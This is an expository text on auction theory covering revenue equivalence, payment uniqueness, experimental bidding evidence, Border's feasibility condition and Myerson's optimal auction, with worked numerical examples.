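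The theorem is about average payments. With two bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the price in an ascending auction is the lower value, while the Dutch price is half the higher value. Both average 1/3, but Vickrey calculated that with n bidders the variance of the price is 2n/(n − 1) times as large in the ascending auction, or four times as large with two. A seller who dislikes risk would therefore prefer the Dutch auction, even if the bidders don't care about risk.

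The identity fixes only the average payment over rivals' types, so a seller can choose among payment rules that have the same T but perform differently when beliefs are mistaken. Myerson's preferred rule applies the identity separately to each set of rivals' reports, so that (with private values) a winner pays the lowest report that would still have won. The distribution of values does not appear in this payment rule, so bidders still have reason to report truthfully even if the seller is wrong about the distribution.

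The half-price rule lacks this protection. Suppose the seller adopts it believing that values are uniform, but the rival's value is actually below v with probability v². A buyer with value v who reports r expects a payoff of (v − r/2)r², which is largest at r = 4v/3, so a buyer with value 0.6 would report 0.8.

Heydenreich and colleagues recount a related theorem for dominant strategies. Green and Laffont (1977) and Holmström (1979) studied rules that always choose the outcome with the highest total value. Holmström showed that if a smooth path connects any two possible types, the payments that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy under such a rule are unique up to an amount that depends only on the other participants' reports. In a single-object auction, each bidder must therefore face the second-price rule plus a charge or subsidy that they cannot influence. Up to that amount, the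 allocation fixes each bidder's payment for every set of rivals' reports, as well as on average.

The same logic applies when the seller doesn't keep all the money. On blockchains, users pay to have transactions included, and the protocol may destroy, or "burn", part of the fee. Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025), in *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, used this logic to study which protocols leave the miner who assembles a block with nothing to gain from running a private auction on the side. They treated the miner as a buyer who pays the burn for the right to include users, and found that the allocation rule determines the burn.

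For example, suppose each user's value is uniform on [0, 1] and there is room for everyone. A miner who loses a burn of B for each user included maximizes (p − B)(1 − p) by charging p = (1 + B)/2. For the miner to prefer a protocol price of 0.75, the burn must be 0.50. A smaller burn would make the miner prefer a lower price, and a larger burn a higher one.

### When the allocation leaves the payment open

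Whether the payments are unique depends on which types are possible. In the earlier example with the values 10 and 16 and no rent for the low type, the high type's rent could lie anywhere from 6Q(10) to 6Q(16). If the low type wins half the time, the high type wins for certain, and the two types are equally likely, the seller's expected revenue can be anything from 7.5 to 9. Two auctions with the same allocation and the same rent for the lowest type can therefore earn different amounts.

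Most earlier work looked for conditions on the set of types that guarantee uniqueness for every allocation rule, or for every efficient one. *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2009) uses a graph of the incentive constraints to test for uniqueness one allocation rule at a time.

The types can be represented as nodes, with an arrow from each node to every other. The length of the arrow from s to t is how much more type t values their own outcome than the one meant for s, before payments. For a single object this is t[Q(t) − Q(s)]. Type t will pose as s unless T(t) ≤ T(s) + t[Q(t) − Q(s)], so t's payment can exceed s's by at most the arrow's length. A payment rule is truthful if it meets this limit for every arrow.

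Going from s to t and back again costs

t[Q(t) − Q(s)] + s[Q(s) − Q(t)] = (t − s)[Q(t) − Q(s)].

This round-trip cost equals the width of the range that the two direct constraints allow for T(t) − T(s). For the values 10 and 16, it is 6[Q(16) − Q(10)], or 3 in the example above.

Routes through other types may be shorter than the direct one. Adding up the constraints along any route from s to t shows that the difference T(t) − T(s) cannot exceed the route's total length. It therefore cannot exceed the shortest distance from s to t, defined as the lowest length that any route achieves or approaches. Routes back from t to s give the lower limit in the same way. Both limits are attainable, because the shortest distances from a fixed node satisfy every constraint and so form a valid payment rule. Heydenreich and colleagues concluded that payments are unique up to a constant if and only if, for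 every pair of types, the shortest distances there and back sum to zero. They proved this for dominant strategies, holding the others' reports fixed, and then extended it to other forms of incentive compatibility.

The criterion explains why a continuous range of values works. A trip from a to b and back in equal steps adds up to one step's width times Q(b) − Q(a). This is the gap from the proof of the envelope formula, and it shrinks to zero as the steps get narrower. With values in whole cents, the difference between the payments at a and b could vary by at most one cent.

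Uniqueness can also fail when the types fill an interval, if the type is only a label and the buyer's willingness to pay is some increasing function h(v) of it. For each step from one type to another, truthful reporting then fixes the change in payment only to within a range, whose width is the change in h times the change in Q. If only one of the two functions jumps at a point, this width shrinks to zero there as the steps get narrower. If both jump at the same point, the product of the two jumps remains however narrow the steps are.

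Suppose, for example, that types run from 0 to 1, with h(v) = v for types below 1/2 and h(v) = v + 1 for types of 1/2 or more. The seller serves exactly the types of 1/2 or more, so h and Q both jump at 1/2. Buyers just below the jump would pay almost 0.5, and those at or above it would pay at least 1.5. Any price from 0.5 to 1.5 produces the same allocation, so the seller's revenue can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

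With the same buyers, a rule that serves everyone from type 0.3 upward fixes the price at 0.3, and one that serves everyone from 0.7 upward fixes it at 1.7. More than one price is possible only if the two jumps also occur on the same side of the point. If type 1/2 goes unserved while every higher type is served, the price must be 1.5. The set of types is the same in all these cases, so whether payments are unique depends on the allocation rule as well.

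A finite set of types does not always leave slack in the payments. The 2007 version of Heydenreich and colleagues' paper gives an example with three types and three outcomes. The table shows how much each type values each outcome.

| Type | Outcome a | Outcome b | Outcome c | Outcome the rule assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 4 | 3 | a |
| y | 1 | 4 | 1 | b |
| z | 2 | 5 | 3 | c |

Type x prefers c to a by 1, so c must cost at least 1 more than a. Type z also prefers c to a by 1, so c can cost at most 1 more. Since z prefers b to c by 2, b must cost at least 2 more than c, and so at least 3 more than a. Type y prefers b to a by 3, so b can cost at most 3 more than a. These limits fix every difference between payments. They sum to zero around the trip from a to b and back through c, but not around the direct trip from a to b and back.

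This uniqueness depends on exact coincidences between the valuations. If z valued c at 3.5, the extra charge for c could be anything from 1 to 1.5.

For richer sets of types, uniqueness follows from much weaker assumptions. Heydenreich and colleagues proved that payments are unique for every rule that can be implemented in dominant strategies if there are finitely many outcomes, valuations change continuously with the type, and the set of types is connected (roughly, all in one piece). Where the types that receive one outcome border those that receive another, types near the border are almost indifferent between the two outcomes, which fixes the difference in price.

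When the outcomes include lotteries over a finite set, connectedness is not enough. Chung and Olszewski (2007), in *A non-differentiable approach to revenue equivalence*, gave a sufficient condition that is stronger than connectedness but weaker than requiring a smooth path between any two types.

### Different auctions can choose different winners

People often quote revenue equivalence as the claim that all the standard auctions earn the same revenue. This combines two claims. The first, that auctions with the same allocation have the same expected payments, follows from incentive compatibility. The second, that the standard auctions have the same allocation, depends on how people bid in equilibrium.

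In an example from Vickrey's 1961 paper, the auctions choose different winners even though only one bidder has private information. Bidder 1's value is uniform on [0, 1], and bidder 2's value is a publicly known number A. In an ascending auction, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays the lower value, so the average price is A − A²/2 when A is at most 1.

The Dutch auction is harder to analyse. If bidder 2 always made the same bid, bidder 1 would bid just above it, so bidder 2 has to randomize. In Vickrey's equilibrium with A = 0.8, bidder 2 bids between 0.4 and 0.64. If bidder 1's value is 0.6, they bid about 0.53 and win about 47% of the time, whereas they would never win the ascending auction.

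The payment identity still holds for bidder 1 in both auctions. In the Dutch auction, bidder 1 with a value of 0.6 bids 0.533 and wins with probability 0.474, so the expected payment is 0.533 × 0.474 = 0.253. The identity gives the same payment by subtracting the area under this bidder's Q up to 0.6, which is 0.032, from the expected value of the object, which is 0.6 × 0.474 = 0.285.

The two auctions differ in revenue, however. With A = 0.8, the average price is 0.48 in the ascending auction and about 0.57 in the Dutch auction. With A = 0.2, the ascending auction earns slightly more, 0.18 against 0.173 in the Dutch auction. Vickrey put the crossover near A = 0.43.

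Part of the difference comes from bidder 2, whose expected profit at A = 0.8 falls from 0.32 in the ascending auction to 0.16 in the Dutch auction. Bidder 2 has no private information and so no other type to imitate. Truthful reporting therefore does not restrict what bidder 2 pays, and the allocation alone cannot determine the seller's revenue from this bidder.

The allocation can also change when the bidders are alike but the rules treat them differently. Riley and Samuelson analysed a "matching auction", in which buyer 1 names a price and buyer 2 can take the object at that price, like a tenant with the right to match any offer for the house. Buyer 2 matches any price below their own value. If both buyers' values are uniformly distributed and the seller sets no minimum price, buyer 1 does best to offer half their own value. Buyer 2 then wins three times out of four, sometimes with the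 lower value.

Buyer 1 wins with probability v/2, and buyer 2 with probability 2v, capped at 1. Putting these into the payment identity gives average payments of 1/12 from buyer 1 and 1/6 from buyer 2. The seller therefore earns 1/4 on average, compared with 1/3 in the standard auctions. Riley and Samuelson's version had a minimum price of 1/2 and earned 3/8, compared with 5/12 for a standard auction with the same minimum.

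### How people bid in the laboratory

Experimenters can test these predictions because they assign each subject a private value for the object. They pay the winner the difference between that value and the price, and compare each bid with the bid that theory predicts. Under the standard assumptions, the first-price, second-price, Dutch and ascending auctions should all give the seller the same revenue on average.

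*Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993) stressed that part of this prediction doesn't depend on risk neutrality. A bidder in a Dutch auction faces the same decision as in a first-price auction, and with private values, bidding up to one's value is the best strategy in both the second-price and the ascending auction. Revenue should therefore match within each pair, even if bidders dislike risk. Kagel and Levin reported that in experiments, revenue is systematically higher in the sealed-bid auction of each pair.

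Subjects in first-price auctions consistently bid more than the risk-neutral equilibrium predicts. Overbidding also appears in Dutch and all-pay auctions. Risk aversion is the natural explanation, because a higher bid reduces the chance of ending up with nothing. Suppose a gain of x is worth xʳ to a bidder, where r is between 0 and 1 and a lower r means more risk aversion. If n bidders have uniformly distributed values and the same r, each bids (n − 1)/(n − 1 + r) of their value in equilibrium. For two bidders with r = 1/2, this is two thirds of the value instead of the risk-neutral half.

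The higher value still wins, but the seller now earns 4/9 instead of 1/3. Risk aversion does not change bids in a second-price auction, so the seller still earns 1/3 there. The two auctions have the same allocation but different expected payments, so if this explanation is right, overbidding in first-price auctions is evidence against the assumption of risk neutrality.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1985), in *Experimental Development of Sealed-Bid Auction Theory*, ran experiments to control for risk aversion, including one series that used a convex transformation of profits. Such a transformation rewards large profits disproportionately. If the experimenter pays x² for a profit of x, a subject with r = 1/2 values the result at exactly x, and should bid as a risk-neutral bidder would without the transformation. Subjects who still bid too much must have some reason other than risk aversion.

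Another possible reason is that small mistakes reduce a bidder's expected gain very little. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], a risk-neutral subject with value 0.8 should bid 0.40, for an expected gain of 0.32. Bidding 0.45 lowers that gain only to 0.315. A subject may not notice a loss of less than 2%, or may not think it worth avoiding. Under this explanation, subjects can be risk neutral without playing the exact equilibrium.

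Subjects in second-price auctions also bid more than the theory predicts. Risk aversion can't explain this, because bidding one's value is the best strategy whatever the other bidders do and whatever one's attitude to risk. The overbidding therefore casts doubt on the assumption that participants recognize their best strategy.

EconPort, an online resource on experimental economics, explains that the overbidding can persist because bidders still make a profit on average. Suppose a subject with value 0.8 bids 0.9 against one rival who bids truthfully and whose value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The extra 0.1 changes the outcome only when the rival's value is between 0.8 and 0.9. This happens one time in ten, and the subject then loses 0.05 on average, so overbidding lowers the expected gain from 0.32 to 0.315.

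In an ascending auction, bidders can see the current price, and anyone who wins above their value always loses money. Subjects can compare the price with their value at each step and learn to stop before they lose anything. Under the revelation principle, the ascending auction and the second-price sealed-bid auction are equivalent because they correspond to the same direct mechanism, but people seem to find the best strategy more easily in the ascending one.

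Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987) dropped the assumption of independent values in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*. Each subject knew their own value exactly, but a high value for one subject made high values for the others more likely. Under these conditions, theory predicts that an ascending auction earns more than a first-price auction, rather than the same amount. It also predicts that public information about rivals' values raises revenue in a first-price auction.

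With private values, truthful bidding is the best strategy in a second-price auction even if values are not independent and bidders are not risk neutral, so the auction's revenue should equal that of the ascending auction. Kagel and Levin cite the 1987 experiments as evidence against this equality. Relaxing both assumptions would not explain the gap, because the prediction does not depend on either.

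## Which allocation rules truthful payments can support

The payment identity assigns a payment to every type for any function Q, including functions under which buyers would lie. Before using it, a seller must check two conditions. First, Q must not fall as the type rises, because otherwise no payments will make buyers report truthfully. Second, a seller with only one object must be able to give every type the chance of winning that Q specifies.

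### Why the chance of winning cannot fall

Suppose a seller wants to favour buyers who value the object less, and plans to serve a buyer with value 10 with probability 0.8 and a buyer with value 16 with probability 0.3. The low type's extra chance of 0.5 is worth 5 to them, so they will report honestly only if it costs them at most 5:

T(10) − T(16) ≤ 5.

The same extra chance is worth 8 to the high type, who will pose as the low type unless it costs at least 8:

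T(10) − T(16) ≥ 8.

No payments satisfy both constraints. If the two types swapped deals, their combined payment would stay the same, but the combined value of their chances (low type first) would rise from 8 + 4.8 = 12.8 to 3 + 12.8 = 15.8. They would gain 3 in total whatever the payments are, so at least one type must prefer the other's deal. If the seller reverses the two probabilities, both constraints hold as long as the high type pays 5 to 8 more than the low type.

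In general, when we add the two truthful-reporting constraints for types v and w, the payments cancel and leave vQ(v) + wQ(w) ≥ vQ(w) + wQ(v). This rearranges to

(v − w)(Q(v) − Q(w)) ≥ 0.

If v is above w, Q(v) must therefore be at least Q(w).

### Why a non-falling rule is enough

Myerson also proved the converse in 1981. If Q never falls as the type rises, the payments given by the identity make reporting truthfully the best choice for every type.

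A buyer of type v who reports r gets U(r) + (v − r)Q(r), as in the derivation of the envelope formula. Under the payment identity, honesty gives them U(v) = U(r) + ∫ᵣᵛ Q(s) ds. Subtracting the first from the second gives

loss from reporting r = ∫ᵣᵛ [Q(s) − Q(r)] ds.

- If r is below v, every type s between them has Q(s) ≥ Q(r), so the loss is at least zero.
- If r is above v, the integral runs backwards and equals the integral of Q(r) − Q(s) from v to r. Since Q(r) ≥ Q(s) there, the loss is again at least zero.

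The loss from reporting r instead of v is the area between the graph of Q and a horizontal line at height Q(r), from r to v. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed and Q(v) = v, this is a triangle of area (v − r)²/2. A bidder with value 0.8 who reports 0.4 loses 0.08, which is the difference between 0.32 and 0.24 in the earlier table for the half-price rule.

The proof does not require Q to be continuous, so it covers fixed prices and other rules with jumps. Where Q is flat, the loss from misreporting within that range is zero, because all types there have the same chance of winning and make the same payment.

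### Why the envelope formula alone is not enough

Suppose a single buyer has a value v between 0 and 1, and the seller sets the chance of winning at Q(v) = 1 − v. If payments follow the payment identity and a buyer with value 0 gets no rent, the rent is v − v²/2 and the payment is −v²/2. The seller therefore pays a buyer with a high value to accept a small chance of winning.

Suppose a buyer who reports r wins with probability 1 − r and receives a payment of r²/2. If the buyer's value is v, the expected payoff is v(1 − r) + r²/2. Its slope in r is r − v, which is zero at the truthful report r = v, as the envelope formula requires. But the truth is the worst report, because any other report r raises the payoff by (v − r)²/2. A buyer with value 0.5 gets 0.375 by reporting truthfully and 0.5 by reporting either 0 or 1.

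The envelope formula is a local condition, so it only rules out lies whose gain is roughly proportional to their size. Here a lie of 0.01 gains only 0.00005, which is too small to affect the slope, but larger lies gain much more. Monotonicity is the global condition that makes these second-order effects losses.

The constraints between neighbouring types imply monotonicity, but the implication disappears when we take the limit. When Q is smooth, the product (v − w)(Q(v) − Q(w)) shrinks with the square of the distance between the types, so it vanishes when we divide by the distance and let w approach v. With finitely many types we take no limit, and the constraints between neighbours are enough to ensure that Q does not fall as the type rises and that no type gains by reporting a more distant one.

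### Rules with jumps and more general outcomes

The slope of a buyer's payoff in their report can also miss profitable lies when Q jumps. Suppose a seller intends to serve buyers with values of 0.5 and above but charges 0.4. The slope is zero at the truthful report for every buyer except one with value exactly 0.5, because slightly changing the report doesn't change the outcome. But a buyer with value 0.45 gains 0.05 by reporting 0.5.

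Sinander replaces the usual first-order condition with one that also works at jumps. If every type s in some interval reports s + m instead of s, their total payoff depends on m. The *outer first-order condition* requires that, for every interval of types, the slope of this total in m be zero at m = 0.

When the price is 0.4, raising all reports by a small m lets buyers with values just below 0.5 win. Each gains about 0.1, so the total rises by about 0.1m and the condition fails. When the price is 0.5, the same shift lets in buyers who each lose between 0 and m, so the total falls by m²/2 and the condition holds.

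Together with absolutely continuous payoffs, this is the local optimality that Sinander proves equivalent to the envelope formula. Because the equivalence works in both directions, it helps to show which rules payments can support. Earlier theorems required either that the outcome be a number, such as a quantity, or that payoffs be quasi-linear. Sinander drops both requirements at once. Outcomes need only have a suitable partial order, and a payment may hurt some types more than others. The argument has three main steps:

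1. Take any rule that gives higher types higher outcomes, and choose payments so that the envelope formula holds.
2. By the equivalence, small lies bring no first-order gain.
3. Assume that higher types are more willing to pay for higher outcomes, a property that economists call *single crossing*. This extends the result from small lies to large ones.

One application is selling information. One signal is more informative than another if it is at least as useful for every decision anyone might face. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions. Sinander shows that a seller can use payments to support any increasing rule, meaning one that gives higher types more informative signals. Payments can also support some rules that give two types unranked signals, but those two buyers would gain by sharing what they learned. If buyers can share, payments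 can support only increasing rules.

### Whether one object can deliver the promised chances

A rule that never falls can still promise too much, as Q(v) = 1 does with two bidders. For N bidders who are alike and whom the seller treats alike, a non-falling Q is feasible if and only if, for every type v,

N ∫ᵥᵇ Q(s)f(s) ds ≤ 1 − F(v)ᴺ.

The left side is the probability that the object goes to a bidder with a type above v. The integral gives the chance that one particular bidder has such a type and wins, and we can add these chances across bidders because two bidders never win together. The right side is the probability that at least one bidder has a type above v. The object can go to such a bidder only if there is one, so the left side cannot exceed the right, and the condition is necessary.

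Showing that the condition is sufficient is much harder. Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2018), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, recount that Maskin and Riley drew attention to the question while studying auctions with risk-averse bidders. Matthews then proposed the condition and conjectured that it was sufficient, and Border (1991), in *Implementation of Reduced Form Auctions*, proved the conjecture.

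For two uniform bidders with Q(v) = v, the left side is 2∫ᵥ¹ s ds = 1 − v², which equals the right side at every v. According to *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (2025), equality at a threshold means that whenever at least one bidder's type is above it, the object always goes to a bidder whose type is above it. Equality at every threshold therefore means that the highest type always wins.

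Now suppose the seller promises the object to every type above 1/2 and to no type below it. The chance of winning never falls as the type rises, and each bidder would win half the time on average, so the condition holds at v = 0. But it fails at v = 1/2, where the left side is 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the right side is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The difference of 1/4 is the chance that both bidders have values above 1/2, in which case the seller has promised one object to two people.

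The seller can repair the rule by tossing a coin whenever both values are above 1/2 or both are below it. Types above 1/2 then win with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and types below win with probability 1/4. The condition now holds everywhere, with equality at v = 1/2. By the payment identity, types above 1/2 pay 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the jump of 1/2 in their chance of winning. The seller's expected revenue from the two bidders is 1/4, compared with 1/3 when the higher value always wins.

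Treating a range of types alike, as the coin toss does, is called *pooling*. For a buyer choosing among sellers of different quality, *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) interprets Border's condition to mean that pooling types is always feasible, but no rule can discriminate between types more sharply than one that always picks the most extreme type. In the auction, that rule awards the object to the bidder with the highest value.

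When bidders differ, the full test has one inequality for every combination of thresholds, with a separate threshold for each bidder. For finite sets of types, *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) gives a sufficient set of inequalities whose number grows only linearly with the total number of bidder types. For continuous types and non-falling rules, *Reduced Forms* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2026) shows that the seller need only check the thresholds along a single curve.

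To see where the curve comes from, let uᵢ be the probability that bidder i's type is below their threshold, and let xᵢ be their chance of winning at the threshold. Raising uᵢ lowers the left side of the inequality at rate xᵢ and the right side at a rate equal to the product of the other bidders' u's. The inequality is tightest where these two rates are equal for each bidder. There, uᵢxᵢ equals the product of all the u's, so it is the same for every bidder. The curve consists of the thresholds at which uᵢxᵢ is the same for every bidder.

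Similar simple conditions exist for several identical units when each bidder wants one. For some other basic problems, such as deciding whether to build a bridge, Gopalan and colleagues proved that no exact and computationally usable conditions exist unless some complexity classes widely believed to be distinct are equal. Bhawalkar, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design via the Interim Relaxation*, start from interim rules that have to respect the limits only on average. The rule promising the object to everyone with a value above 1/2 would pass this test. Their mechanism then approaches buyers one at a time and withholds some of the promised items so that the final allocation is feasible. It earns at least 1/3.16 of the best possible revenue when buyers' values for different items add up, for a broad class of limits on who can get what.

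### What truthfulness on average adds

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that a bidder's *average* chance of winning not fall as their type rises. For truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy, the chance must not fall for any set of reports the rivals might make. The same two-type argument shows this when the rivals' reports are held fixed.

Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, give an example that meets the first requirement and fails the second. Two bidders have independent values uniform on [0, 1]. The higher value wins, unless the values are too far apart, in which case the seller keeps the object. (They suggest a regulator who blocks an innovation that would cut one firm's costs by much more than its rival's, for fear of creating a monopoly.)

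Suppose a bidder wins exactly when their value is higher than the rival's by at most 0.3. Against a rival with value 0.2, a bidder with value 0.4 wins but one with value 0.9 loses, so no payments can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. But if the rival's value is uniform on [0, 1], a bidder with value v wins with probability min(v, 0.3), which never falls as v rises. The payment identity therefore gives payments that make truthful reporting best for a bidder who doesn't know the rival's value.

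Like the half-price rule, this mechanism relies on bidders having the right beliefs and not seeing each other's reports. A dominant strategy needs neither.

In many settings, a seller can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy without lowering expected revenue. Manelli and Vincent proved this for single-object auctions in 2010, and Gershkov and colleagues extended it to a much wider class of decisions. If payoffs are linear in types and money, and types are independent, private and one-dimensional, then every Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism has a dominant-strategy replacement with the same expected payoffs and total surplus. The types can be continuous or discrete. If every type was willing to take part in the original mechanism, no type expects to lose by taking part in the replacement, even after learning the others' reports.

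For the rule with the largest gap of 0.3, the replacement gives a bidder with value v the object with probability min(v, 0.3), whatever the other bidder reports. The seller could produce the same chances of winning with posted prices. The seller offers the object to bidder 1 with probability 0.3, to bidder 2 with probability 0.3, and otherwise makes no offer. Each offer is at a random price, uniform between 0 and 0.3. A bidder with value 0.9 accepts any such offer, so they win with probability 0.3 and pay 0.15 on average when they win, which makes their expected payment 0.045. The payment identity gives the same amount for the original rule, ∫₀^0.3 s ds = 0.045.

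Among all rules with the same average chances, the proof picks the one that minimizes the expected sum of squared chances. Suppose that, under this rule, a bidder's higher type had a smaller chance than a lower type against one rival report. Since the bidder's average chance doesn't fall with type, the higher type would need a larger chance than the lower type against another rival report. The seller could then mix the two types' outcomes slightly for both rival reports. This would leave the averages unchanged and make the individual chances more equal, which lowers the sum of squares. Under the rule with the smallest sum, a bidder's chance therefore never falls as their type rises.

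In a small example, two bidders each have a low or high type with equal probability. Each bidder wins with probability 1/2 if the types match and 1/4 if they differ. Against a low rival, a bidder's chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as their own type rises from low to high, but their average chance over the rival's types is 3/8 either way. The replacement rule gives each bidder a 3/8 chance whatever the two types are.

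The replacement preserves expected payoffs, but it can change the outcome for a given pair of reports. In the example with the 0.3 gap, a seller facing values of 0.9 and 0.2 originally kept the object. Under the replacement, the seller sells it half the time, and 60% of those sales go to the stronger bidder. A regulator who adopted the original rule to stop a dominant firm from pulling ahead would lose that protection.

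With more than two possible decisions, even the average chance of each decision can change. Gershkov and colleagues consider two people with private values for a tunnel and a bridge. A person with the lower type expects the planner to build the bridge with probability 25% under the original rule and 7.5% under the replacement. The person's expected payoff stays the same because changes in the chance of the tunnel and in the payments offset this. But the lower chance of a bridge could matter to people who have no say in the decision, such as future users.

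The replacement must also be random. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) shows that no deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism can match the expected payoffs of a mechanism without dominant strategies. However, the seller can do all the randomizing before anyone reports. Andreyanov and colleagues explain that any feasible nondecreasing interim rule is a mixture of deterministic dominant-strategy rules, as with the random posted prices above.

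When the theorem's assumptions don't hold, requiring robustness can reduce expected surplus. In another example from Gershkov and colleagues, each of two bidders has a private signal of 1 or 10, with equal probability, and values the object at their own signal plus twice the other's. The best mechanism that is truthful on average produces an expected surplus of 16.875. If honesty must remain the best choice after a bidder learns the other's signal, the maximum is 16.5.

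Private values do not guarantee equivalence either. Whitmeyer's smallest counterexample has three types and three alternatives. In it, a Bayesian mechanism achieves a surplus of 2/3, but no dominant-strategy mechanism with the same expected payoffs achieves more than 5/9. Whitmeyer also proves that with at least three types and three prizes, equivalence in every environment holds only for a measure-zero set of utility functions.

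## Virtual value and the revenue-maximising rule

A seller who wants to maximise revenue can choose any feasible Q that never falls as the type rises, and Q then determines the payments. Raising one type's chance of winning gives every higher type more rent, so the money that one type brings in is a poor guide to whether serving it raises total revenue. Myerson counted all of this extra rent against the type that causes it, so that the seller can judge each type separately.

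### The average rent

Take one bidder and set the lowest type's rent to zero. The seller doesn't know the bidder's type, so we average the envelope formula over all types:

E[U(v)] = ∫ₐᵇ [∫ₐᵛ Q(s) ds] f(v) dv.

This sum goes through the types v and, for each one, adds up Q(s) over all the types s below it. We get the same total if we go through the types s instead and count, for each one, the types above it that collect Q(s) as part of their rent. Those types have a total probability of 1 − F(s), so

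E[U(v)] = ∫ₐᵇ Q(s)(1 − F(s)) ds.

Multiplying and dividing by the density turns this back into an average over types:

E[U(v)] = E[Q(v) × (1 − F(v))/f(v)].

The fraction (1 − F)/f is the *inverse hazard rate*. The hazard rate, f/(1 − F), comes from the study of breakdowns. As *Preliminary notes on auction design* explains, if F(t) is the probability that a device has failed by age t, the hazard rate is the rate at which devices still working at age t fail. In an auction, the inverse hazard rate is the probability that a buyer's type is above v, divided by the density of types at v. It is large when serving a few buyers at v means leaving rent to many buyers above them.

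For the two uniform bidders, Q(v) = v and the inverse hazard rate is 1 − v. Each bidder's expected rent is therefore the average of v(1 − v), which is 1/6, as before.

### Virtual value

The bidder's expected payment is the expected surplus, E[vQ(v)], minus the expected rent. Both are now averages of Q(v) times something, so we can combine them:

E[T(v)] = E[φ(v)Q(v)], where φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

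The function φ(v) is the *virtual value* of type v: the value of serving that type, less the extra rent this forces the seller to leave to higher types. (If the lowest type keeps a rent, we subtract U(a) from the right-hand side.)

For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], φ(v) = 2v − 1, so a buyer with value 0.3 has a virtual value of −0.4. To see why, suppose the seller starts serving a narrow band of types around 0.3, with width d. The band has probability d, so serving it creates a surplus of about 0.3d. But every type above the band can now pose as a type in it, which raises its rent by d. These higher types have probability of about 0.7, so the seller gives up about 0.7d in rent and loses about 0.4d overall.

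There are no types above b to collect rent, so φ(b) = b. Lower types must have virtual values low enough to bring the average of φ over all types down to a, because a seller who always hands over the object can charge at most a, and this revenue must equal the average virtual value. When types start at 0, the average virtual value is therefore 0. If φ also rises with the type, it must be negative for the lowest types, and a seller who cares only about revenue will refuse to serve them.

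### The buyer worth 10 or 16

The same accounting works with two types. Let the buyer value the object at 10 with probability p and at 16 otherwise. Serving the low type with probability q brings in 10q from that type and costs 6q in rent for the high type. There are (1 − p)/p high types for every low type, so the low type's virtual value is

φ(10) = 10 − 6(1 − p)/p.

This is positive only if p exceeds 3/8. The high type's virtual value is 16 whatever p is.

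| Probability of value 10 | Virtual value of type 10 | Revenue at a price of 10 | Revenue at a price of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −8 | 10 | 12 |
| 3/8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

In every row, the gain from cutting the price from 16 to 10 equals the low type's virtual value times that type's probability. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (2018) proves this for any finite list of values. Each type's virtual value is its value minus a correction, which is the gap to the next value up times the probability of all higher types, divided by the type's own probability.

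With finitely many types, truthful reporting allows a range of payments, but any mechanism that could be optimal for revenue charges the most in that range. Here the high type pays 16 − 6q.

### Myerson's optimal auction

With several bidders, each bidder i has a distribution and hence a virtual value function φᵢ. Total expected revenue is the expectation of

φ₁(v₁)q₁(v) + φ₂(v₂)q₂(v) + ...,

where v now stands for the full list of values and qᵢ(v) is bidder i's chance of getting the object given that list. The payments have dropped out. For each list of values, the seller has one object to hand out, and the sum is largest if it goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value. If every virtual value is negative, the seller should keep the object.

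This solution was derived without the requirement that a bidder's chance of winning never fall as their type rises. If the distributions are *regular*, meaning that no bidder's virtual value falls as their type rises, the solution satisfies the requirement anyway. Raising a report then does not lower the bidder's virtual value, so the bidder still wins against any rival reports they would have beaten before.

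The transfers come from applying the payment identity to each set of rival reports, as Myerson preferred. With the rivals' reports fixed, a bidder's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 at some value z. A winner with value v therefore pays v − (v − z) = z, the lowest value at which they would still have won, and losers pay nothing. A bidder's report affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy.

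When the bidders have the same regular distribution, the bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value. The optimal auction is then a second-price auction with a *reserve price*, the lowest price the seller will accept. The reserve is the value v at which φ(v) = 0, which is 1/2 when values are uniform on [0, 1].

Applied to the two uniform bidders, the reserve has these effects:

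| | No reserve | Reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Total expected rent | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Expected surplus | 2/3 | 7/12 |

With a reserve price of 1/2, the seller loses the sale when both values are below 1/2. This happens a quarter of the time, and the average price would have been 1/6, so it costs 1/24 in expected revenue. Half the time, exactly one value is above 1/2, and the reserve raises the average price from 1/4 to 1/2, for an expected gain of 1/8. The reserve changes nothing when both values are above 1/2, so the net gain is 1/8 − 1/24 = 1/12. The bidders lose 1/6, twice what the seller gains, because nobody gets the value of the object when it goes unsold.

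The reserve depends only on where φ crosses zero, so it is the price the seller would ask if there were just one buyer, however many bidders take part. Its benefit shrinks as more bidders join. With n uniform bidders, the reserve raises expected revenue by (1/2)ⁿ/(n + 1), which is the average loss the seller avoids by not selling to bidders with negative virtual values. This is 1/12 with two bidders and about 0.002 with six.

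The reserve price rises with the seller's own value for the object. Under Myerson's rule, the seller sells only if the highest virtual value exceeds that value. If bidders' values are uniform on [0, 1], a bidder with value v has virtual value 2v − 1, so a seller who values the object at 0.4 should refuse any bidder whose value is below 0.7.

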